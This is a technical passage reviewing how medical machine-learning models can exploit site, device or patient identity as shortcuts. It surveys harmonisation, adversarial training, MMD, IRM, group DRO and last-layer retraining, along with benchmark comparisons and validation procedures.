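Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, compared versions of ComBat on several tasks, using both linked and balanced data for each. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, the linked data had 100 patients and 10 controls from one site, and 10 patients and 100 controls from another. To predict which intensive-care patients with sepsis would die, they used 20 sites, and in the linked data all but one patient at each site had the same outcome. The balanced data had equal numbers with each outcome at every site.

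They also proposed PrettYharmonize, a method that avoids using the test labels. It corrects each test person's data twice, once as if the person were a patient and once as if they were a control, and a second model combines the two resulting predictions.

The table gives AUROCs. The last row is for a rule that uses only the site, and its AUROC is calculated from the number of people with each outcome at each site.

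| Method | Dementia, linked | Dementia, balanced | Sepsis, linked | Sepsis, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ComBat fitted on all data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| ComBat fitted on training data, using test labels | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ComBat without labels | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Site alone | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

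ComBat without labels removed much of the target pattern from the linked data, as the formula predicts. For the dementia data, φ is 0.82, so the correction would shrink the average difference between patients and controls by about two-thirds. The result was even worse in a test of age prediction where four sites covered separate age ranges. The average error rose from 6.2 to 15.9 years because the model predicted roughly the same age for everyone.

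Nieto and colleagues present PrettYharmonize as a viable solution, but its scores on the linked data are hard to interpret because the test data had the same link between site and outcome as the training data. Predicting the outcome from site alone would have scored higher than any of the methods. PrettYharmonize requires each person's site as an input, so some of its advantage on sepsis could come from the site. However, it did well on simulated brain data that contained only a site signal, where it reduced balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%. Training on linked data and testing on balanced data would show whether it prevents the shortcut.

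On the balanced data, no method clearly beat pooling the records, and the same was true for predicting age and sex. Balancing therefore seems safer when it leaves enough people in the dataset, though Nieto and colleagues accept that harmonisation might help on other tasks.

### Links that no preprocessing can break

If every patient used device 1 and every control used device 2, a difference between the groups could come from the disease, the devices or any mixture of the two. These explanations fit the data equally well, so no analysis of the data can distinguish them.

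The same problem arises within each person when their label never changes, because only the combined effect of the diagnosis and the personal signature is visible. Recruiting more people can average out personal traits that are unrelated to the disease, but preprocessing cannot separate those traits from the effect of the disease.

New recordings can break the link between device and diagnosis. If the same people are recorded on both devices, the differences between their recordings show the effect of the device separately from that of the disease. Nieto and colleagues mention this approach, known as travelling subjects, along with scanning test objects called phantoms. Both methods cost money, and their estimates become outdated as equipment changes. Both methods also correct only the differences that someone has modelled, and a network may rely on others, as happened with the photoacoustic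 images.

Other links depend on who takes part. If every patient takes a certain drug and no control does, the study needs untreated patients or controls who take the drug for another reason.

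## Training and editing models to ignore identity

When a dataset can't be balanced without losing too many people, developers can try to stop the network from using identity. Some methods penalise embeddings that reveal who a record came from. Others change which errors count most in training, or edit the finished model. Careful comparisons have seldom found these methods much better than well-tuned ordinary training. If each person has a fixed label, a network can't remove all information about identity and still predict the label.

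### Training against a second network

In adversarial training, an encoder turns each record into an embedding *h*, a classifier predicts the label from it, and a third network, the adversary, tries to identify the person. The adversary learns to recognise people, while the encoder learns to help the classifier and hinder the adversary. Ozdenizci and colleagues train the encoder and classifier to minimise the average of

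−log q(y|h) + λ log q(s|h)

where q(y|h) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, q(s|h) the probability that the adversary gives to the correct person, and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training.

They update the adversary and the other two networks in turn. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a way to update all three at once by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the embedding on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. A single training step therefore trains the adversary to recognise people and the encoder to produce embeddings that make them harder to recognise.

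Ozdenizci and colleagues tested the method on EEG from 48 people who imagined moving their left or right hand, always training on 40 people and testing on the other eight. The adversary improved accuracy on new people for two of three networks (p = 0.003 and p = 0.02), but not for the third, a very small network called EEGNet (p = 0.59). Accuracy rose by 14 points for one person, but the researchers acknowledge that the gains were not consistently large.

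The ease of identifying a person from a network's embeddings does not explain which networks benefited from the penalty. Without the penalty, the adversary identified the person from EEGNet's embeddings 48.5% of the time, compared with only 31.4% for one of the two networks that improved.

Each person in this experiment supplied 100 trials for each hand, so knowing the person gave no information about the label, as the method assumes. The adversary therefore reduced differences between people that made the label harder to predict, rather than blocking an identity shortcut.

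### If each person has a fixed label

Let Z be the embedding, S the person and Y the label, and let I(Z;S) be the mutual information between embedding and person. With a fixed label, the person determines the label, so

I(Z;S) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;S|Y)

The last term is the information the embedding contains about the person beyond the diagnosis. Neither term on the right can be negative, so I(Z;Y) is at most I(Z;S). Therefore, an embedding with no information about the person also has none about the diagnosis.

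With 10 patients and 10 controls, a person's identity carries log<sub>2</sub> 20 = 4.32 bits. The diagnosis accounts for 1 bit, and the other 3.32 distinguish the ten people within each group. An ideal embedding would reveal only the diagnosis, so an adversary could narrow each record down to ten people and identify the right one 10% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing among all 20. If the adversary's accuracy fell to 5%, the embedding would probably have lost the diagnosis too.

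The workable aim is therefore I(Z;S|Y) = 0, meaning the embedding does not distinguish people who have the same diagnosis. *AutoTransfer* (Smedemark-Margulies, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls this *conditional censoring*. Its adversary receives the true label along with the embedding, so hiding the label does not help the encoder. Wong and colleagues do something similar for recording sites in their depression study, using one adversary for patients and another for controls.

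An ordinary adversary with a small λ comes close to the same aim. If the classifier and adversary are both as good as possible, the loss above equals a constant plus

−(1 − λ) I(Z;Y) + λ I(Z;S|Y)

When λ is below 1, training still rewards information about the diagnosis and penalises only the rest of the identity, but above 1 the encoder minimises its loss by removing information about the diagnosis. Real classifiers and adversaries are not ideal, so the encoder may start to lose diagnostic information when λ is well below 1. Ozdenizci and colleagues used values of 0.03 and 0.05.

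However, even perfect independence within each class does not rule out an identity shortcut. Suppose the encoder recognises each of the 20 people and outputs only their memorised diagnosis, a single bit, as the embedding. The classifier makes no errors on the training people, and the adversary cannot distinguish people with the same diagnosis, so both parts of the loss are as low as they can be. Yet the network has learned nothing about the disease. The adversary cannot detect the shortcut because it receives only the embedding, after the encoder has already recognised the person.

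The penalty may still make memorising harder in practice, because the encoder has to recognise people without leaving any trace of how it did so. But this has to be tested on new people, because a low penalty on the training people doesn't show that it has worked.

Conditional censoring works better for devices or hospitals that supplied both patients and controls. In the earlier example of two devices with φ = 0.5, it penalises an embedding that contains only the device, because an adversary can use that embedding to tell devices apart among the patients. It does not penalise an embedding that contains only the correct diagnosis, whereas an ordinary adversary would, because the diagnosis alone carries 0.19 bits about the device. At φ = 1, an embedding that contains only the device escapes the penalty, because device and diagnosis are then the same bit.

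### When the adversary fails but identity remains

Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues show why an adversary's failure is weak evidence. The adversary's average loss, measured in bits, gives only a lower bound on the information in the embedding:

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − loss

where H(S) is the information in the person's identity, or 5.32 bits for 40 equally common people. If the adversary does no better than guessing, its loss is 5.32 bits and the bound is zero. The embedding may still identify everyone, and a stronger adversary might show it. Ozdenizci and colleagues used an adversary with a single linear layer, which cannot detect nonlinear traces.

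An adversary can also fail because the encoder keeps changing how it represents identity. If the adversary has just learned that high values mean scanner 1, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by swapping the high and low values. The adversary is then wrong every time, although the embedding identifies the scanner as well as before.

In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem of removing gender from embeddings built to recognise people. They edited the finished embeddings with an adversarial method, then trained new probes to predict gender from the results. For a voice model, the probes' accuracy fell from 86.1% to 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%, while the error rate in recognising speakers rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. For one model of how people type on a touchscreen, the probes' accuracy rose from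 62.7% to 65.2%. The rise could be chance, but the edit clearly hadn't worked. The same method reduced accuracy to 50% for another typing model, so success on one network does not guarantee success on another.

Developers should therefore freeze the encoder after training and fit new probes to its embeddings, including a nonlinear one. For fixed labels, they should fit the probes separately within each diagnosis.

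The benefits of removing a trait can also fail to carry over to other sites. Yang and colleagues found in a study of chest X-rays that methods for correcting demographic shortcuts could close the gaps in error rates between groups at the training hospital, but the networks that were fairest there were often not the fairest at new hospitals. A developer who picks the fairest of many networks on one hospital's data may be picking one that suits the mix of patients there, so fairness, like accuracy, needs testing at each new hospital.

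### Matching distributions and splitting the embedding

Developers can also penalise differences between people's embeddings without an adversary. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of embeddings by comparing their averages after a nonlinear transformation. Penalising this distance makes embeddings from different people overlap more. A simpler method, CORAL, matches only the means and covariances of the embeddings, or just the covariances in some versions. When each person has only one label, both methods need to compare patients with patients and controls with controls, because matching patients to controls could remove the signs of disease too.

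Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues tried adversaries, MMD and several other penalties on four datasets of brain and muscle signals. The best penalty differed between datasets. The gains were largest for people on whom ordinary training did worst, but results still varied widely between people under every method.

Another family of methods splits the embedding into a task part and a person part, and gives the classifier only the task part. According to Li and colleagues, one seizure detector uses two encoders, one trained to detect seizures and the other to identify the patient, and requires their outputs to add up to the original signal. Another method, ManyDG, estimates a direction *z* for the person and removes it from the feature vector *v*:

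v<sub>⊥</sub> = v − (v·z / z·z) z

For example, if v = (3, 4) and z = (1, 1), then v·z = 7 and z·z = 2, so subtracting (7/2)z from v leaves (−0.5, 0.5). This vector is at right angles to z, so it has no component along the person's direction.

Even if the person part of an embedding identifies people well, the task part may identify them too, because a network can store the same information twice. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues therefore penalise identity information in the task part and reward it in the person part. Splitting the embedding still doesn't solve the problem of labels that are fixed for each person, such as a diagnosis. If the direction that separates people also separates patients from controls, removing it also removes information about the diagnosis. If the encoder has memorised each person's diagnosis, the task part can contain the memorised answers.

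### Choosing pairs across people and sites

Contrastive learning trains a network to place some pairs of records close together and others far apart. The choice of pairs determines what the network can ignore. Wong and colleagues pair each recording with one from a person at another site who has the same diagnosis, and contrast it with people at the same site who have the other diagnosis. With one contrasting record, the loss is

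−ln[ e<sup>−a</sup> / (e<sup>−a</sup> + e<sup>−b</sup>) ]

where *a* is the distance to the record with the same diagnosis and *b* the distance to the other. Suppose an embedding encodes only the site, and different sites are 2 apart. Then a = 2 and b = 0, and the loss is 2.13. If it encodes only the diagnosis, a = 0 and b = 2, and the loss is 0.13. Recognising the site thus makes the loss worse.

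Their full method had a balanced accuracy of 0.63, averaged over the two held-out sites and the eyes-open and eyes-closed conditions, compared with about 0.53 for the best competing model. They then removed parts of the method and tested it on one of these sites. Removing the cross-site pairing raised balanced accuracy from 0.832 to 0.847 on new people from familiar sites, but lowered it from 0.645 to 0.604 on the new site. Removing the adversaries lowered it to 0.529 on the new site.

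This is the pattern one would expect if the full method relied less on the site. But the new site in this test had only 40 controls, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.09 and the effect of the pairing is uncertain. It was also the site that recorded patients and controls in separate periods, which could have affected every score.

Some developers do the opposite and place records from the same person close together. Li and colleagues describe several methods of this kind for ECG and EEG, including two recent foundation models. They argue that if people form clear clusters in the embedding, a later classifier may separate identity from the task more easily, and they cite evaluations in which this helped. The approach could work if there are many people or if the label varies within each person. But if there are few people and each person's label is fixed, well-separated clusters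 also let a classifier memorise each person's diagnosis.

### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group of data. More precisely, it seeks an embedding for which the best linear classifier is the same in every group. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients and controls, and each image has two features:

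| Feature | Correct at hospital A | Correct at hospital B | Best weight at A | Best weight at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the disease | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Mark from the scanner | 95% | 85% | 2.94 | 1.73 |

Each weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), the weight that logistic regression gives to a single feature with values ±1 that is correct with probability *p*. Ordinary training on the pooled images favours the scanner's mark because it is right 90% of the time. IRM penalises the mark because its best weight differs between the hospitals. If the mark were 90% correct at both, its best weight would be the same and IRM would not penalise it.

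Each group must contain both classes. If each person had a fixed label and formed a separate group, the best classifier for each group would always output that person's label, and comparing these classifiers would reveal nothing about the disease. An epilepsy method in the survey by Li and colleagues instead clusters patients into larger groups.

Results with IRM are mixed. In *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026), IRM lowered a baseline network's accuracy in classifying sleep stages in held-out datasets from 73.5% to 70.9%. On six further datasets, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.6%. By contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM clearly improved the diagnosis of eye disease from retinal images.

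### Protecting the worst-served group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>(θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L<sub>g</sub> for the average loss in group *g*. To block a device shortcut, developers define a group for each combination of device and diagnosis. In the 75/25 example, a rule based on the device is right for 75% of people overall, but for nobody in the two smaller groups. A rule based on the disease might be right for 70% in every group. Ordinary training prefers the device, while group DRO prefers the disease.

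Like reweighting, training to minimise the worst group's error works only while the network still makes errors on the training data, so developers need to stop training early or limit the size of the network's weights. Treating each person as a separate group doesn't help when each person's label is fixed, because the network can get every group right by memorising each person's diagnosis.

### Retraining only the last layer

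A network that relies on the scanner may still have learned signs of the disease but given them too little weight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only the final linear layer on a small, balanced set. For the two devices, that set could contain 25 people from each combination of device and diagnosis.

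These should be people the encoder did not see in training. Otherwise the encoder may have memorised their diagnoses and separated their embeddings accordingly, and the new layer would learn to use that separation. Even with new people, Cover's theorem implies that a layer with 200 inputs can fit any set of labels for 100 people, so the layer needs a strong penalty on its weights or a shorter embedding.

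Retraining one layer is quick, so developers can repeat it with many different balanced sets and average the results. But retraining that layer cannot recover a sign of the disease that the encoder never learned. Gradient starvation can prevent the encoder from learning such a sign, and a low score with the new layer would be a hint that this happened.

Erasure methods such as LEACE also work on a trained model, removing identity information from its embeddings without changing its weights. They work best when the label varies between samples from the same person. If each person has one fixed label, such as a diagnosis, erasing identity also erases the information needed to predict that label.

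### What fair comparisons found

The best-known test of these methods is DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) to compare methods on equal terms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested 14 algorithms, including ordinary training, adversaries, MMD, CORAL, IRM and group DRO, on seven datasets. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm in each test and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 networks in all.

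No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. On four of the datasets, well-tuned ordinary training averaged 81.9%, compared with an average of 81.6% for the best published results on each. This is partly because the researchers used a larger network than some of the earlier studies. They acknowledge that competing methods might also improve with stronger implementations.

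These results are strong evidence against expecting any of the methods to help by default, but they do not show how well the methods block a strong identity shortcut. The groups in these datasets include picture styles, rotation angles and wildlife camera locations. In all but one dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expected the group to change how images look, but not their correct labels. The exception was a set of coloured digits, built so that colour predicts the label differently in each group. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) notes that most special methods beat ordinary training on artificial tasks of this kind. A medical dataset with a strong link between hospital and diagnosis may fall between these artificial tasks and the datasets where the group changes only how images look.

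More recent work on body signals mostly agrees with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives in two settings. None was significantly better than ordinary training in either setting, and several were significantly worse in one. ERM++, a refined form of ordinary training, was the most competitive, with a gain of 0.8 points. *REVELIO* (2025) cites a 2026 benchmark on combining several types of data, where special methods were only marginally better than ordinary training. In the sleep study, MMD did slightly better than the baseline on held-out datasets (75.0% against 73.5%), but IRM did worse.

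Larger gains come mainly from papers that propose a new method. *PhaseAT* (2026) trains networks to give stable answers when the phases of an image's spatial frequencies change. On tumour slides from hospitals not used in training, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and about 81–82% for other recent methods. When the training slides all came from one particular hospital, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 74.3%. Gains of this size would matter in practice if other teams can reproduce them.

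For EEG, *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) reports a gain of 3.5 points from mixing data across people. The networks were trained on data from five people and tested on data from two. Five repeats with different random seeds make this figure more stable, but do not show whether the gain would hold for a third test person.

Li and colleagues also warn that, in EEG studies, choices such as how to filter the signal or which people to exclude can change accuracy by as much as the improvement claimed for a new method. Even if a paper uses the same data for its own method and the baseline, its developers may have settled on choices that favour their method. Li and colleagues recommend shared benchmarks with fixed splits, and point to the 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge, which had data from over 3,000 people and whose organisers ran the submitted models themselves.

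### Using identity openly

Sometimes it is best to tell the model who the person is. Suppose tiredness raises a feature by 1 in person A and lowers it by 1 in person B. A model can use this feature only if it has separate weights for each person. The sleep-deprivation data that Lin and colleagues studied resemble this case, since people's embeddings changed in unrelated directions.

A common design has a large shared network and a small final layer for each person. Li and colleagues describe one for electrodes implanted in the brain, whose positions differ from patient to patient. Developers train the shared network on data from all the patients, then fit only the final layer to each new one. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning a network on a small amount of labelled data from a new person worked clearly better than using it unchanged.

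Three conditions make this the right choice:

- The label varies within each person.
- The model will serve the same people for some time, as with a brain–computer interface or a seizure monitor.
- New users can supply calibration records, with labels for each state if the model needs separate weights.

Even without labels, developers can align a new person's signals with those of the people in the training data. Li and colleagues warn against treating all the people in the training data as a single group when doing this, because they may differ from each other as much as they differ from the new person. Aligning someone with the average of very different people can lower accuracy.

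Calibrating a model to each patient makes no sense for a fixed diagnosis. The new patient's diagnosis is what the model is meant to predict, and no patient can supply records both with and without the disease. A layer fitted to each person in the training set would just learn to output that person's diagnosis.

Hospitals are a different case, because each can have both patients and controls. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the odds of pneumonia were 43 times as high at one hospital as at the other. If developers give the model a separate offset for each hospital, the offset can account for that difference, so the model doesn't have to infer the hospital from the image. The offset shifts all of a hospital's scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of patients within the hospital. At a new hospital, developers can replace it with one that fits the local rate. But the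 network may still infer the hospital from the image, so it needs the same φ test as any other model.

### Choosing a method

The type of label and the available groups rule out most of the options.

| Situation | What to try after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Varying label, no data from new users | An adversary or MMD across people |
| Varying label, unlabelled records from new users | Normalisation or alignment for each person |
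| Varying label, labelled records from new users | A small layer for each person |
| Fixed label, every site has patients and controls | Balancing, last-layer retraining or group DRO; then penalties on the site within each diagnosis |
| Fixed label, and the person is the only known identity | More people and a smaller or more strongly regularised model |
| Site or device completely determines the label | New recordings; no training method can separate the two |

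The number of test people limits how small a difference between methods developers can detect. Suppose the difference in accuracy between two methods varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 48 test people, the margin of error on the average difference is 1.96 × 10/√48, or 2.8 points. Reducing it to one point would take 384 people. With a few dozen people, developers can't detect a small improvement, so the simplest method is the sensible default. Last-layer retraining and group DRO also need enough people in the smallest combination of site and diagnosis. If that group has only five people, both methods will largely fit those people's peculiarities.

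The way settings are chosen can affect a model's score more than the choice of method. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked settings using data from the test group, ordinary training scored 2.3 points higher, more than twice the largest gain from any special method. If researchers tune a new method this way but not the baseline, the new method can appear better when it isn't.

Researchers disagree about which validation data to use instead. Ozdenizci and colleagues chose λ on held-back trials from the training people, looking for a value that made people harder to recognise without lowering accuracy on the task. In DomainBed, validation on held-back images from the training groups also worked better than leaving out one group at a time. But many of its datasets have only four groups, so with one set aside for testing, leaving out another removes a third of the training data. Leaving out six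 of 60 training people would remove only a tenth. For a fixed label, validation on the training people is unsafe because it favours the settings that recognise them best.

A procedure that avoids these problems is:

1. Set aside the test people before trying anything, along with whole sites if the model will be used at new ones.
2. Divide the remaining people into five or ten groups, and choose settings by their average score on the group left out of training. To choose settings for new sites, leave out one training site at a time.
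3. Tune ordinary training first, and give every other method the same number of trials. Include λ = 0 among the settings of any method with a penalty.
4. Look at the people on whom the model does worst as well as at the average. Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues choose the method with the highest lower-quartile accuracy across validation people, to avoid fitting the choice to a few easy ones. This needs a varying label or many people, since accuracy for someone with a fixed label is often close to 0 or 1.
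5. Keep a special method only if it beats ordinary training by more than the margin of error, calculated from the differences for each person.
6. Run the chosen model once on the test people. Where the data allow it, add the φ test and a new probe for identity within each diagnosis.

If the φ test still shows a shortcut, developers shouldn't return to step 2 and tune until it disappears, because they would then be using the test people for validation. They need to either test on new people or report the result with the shortcut still present.
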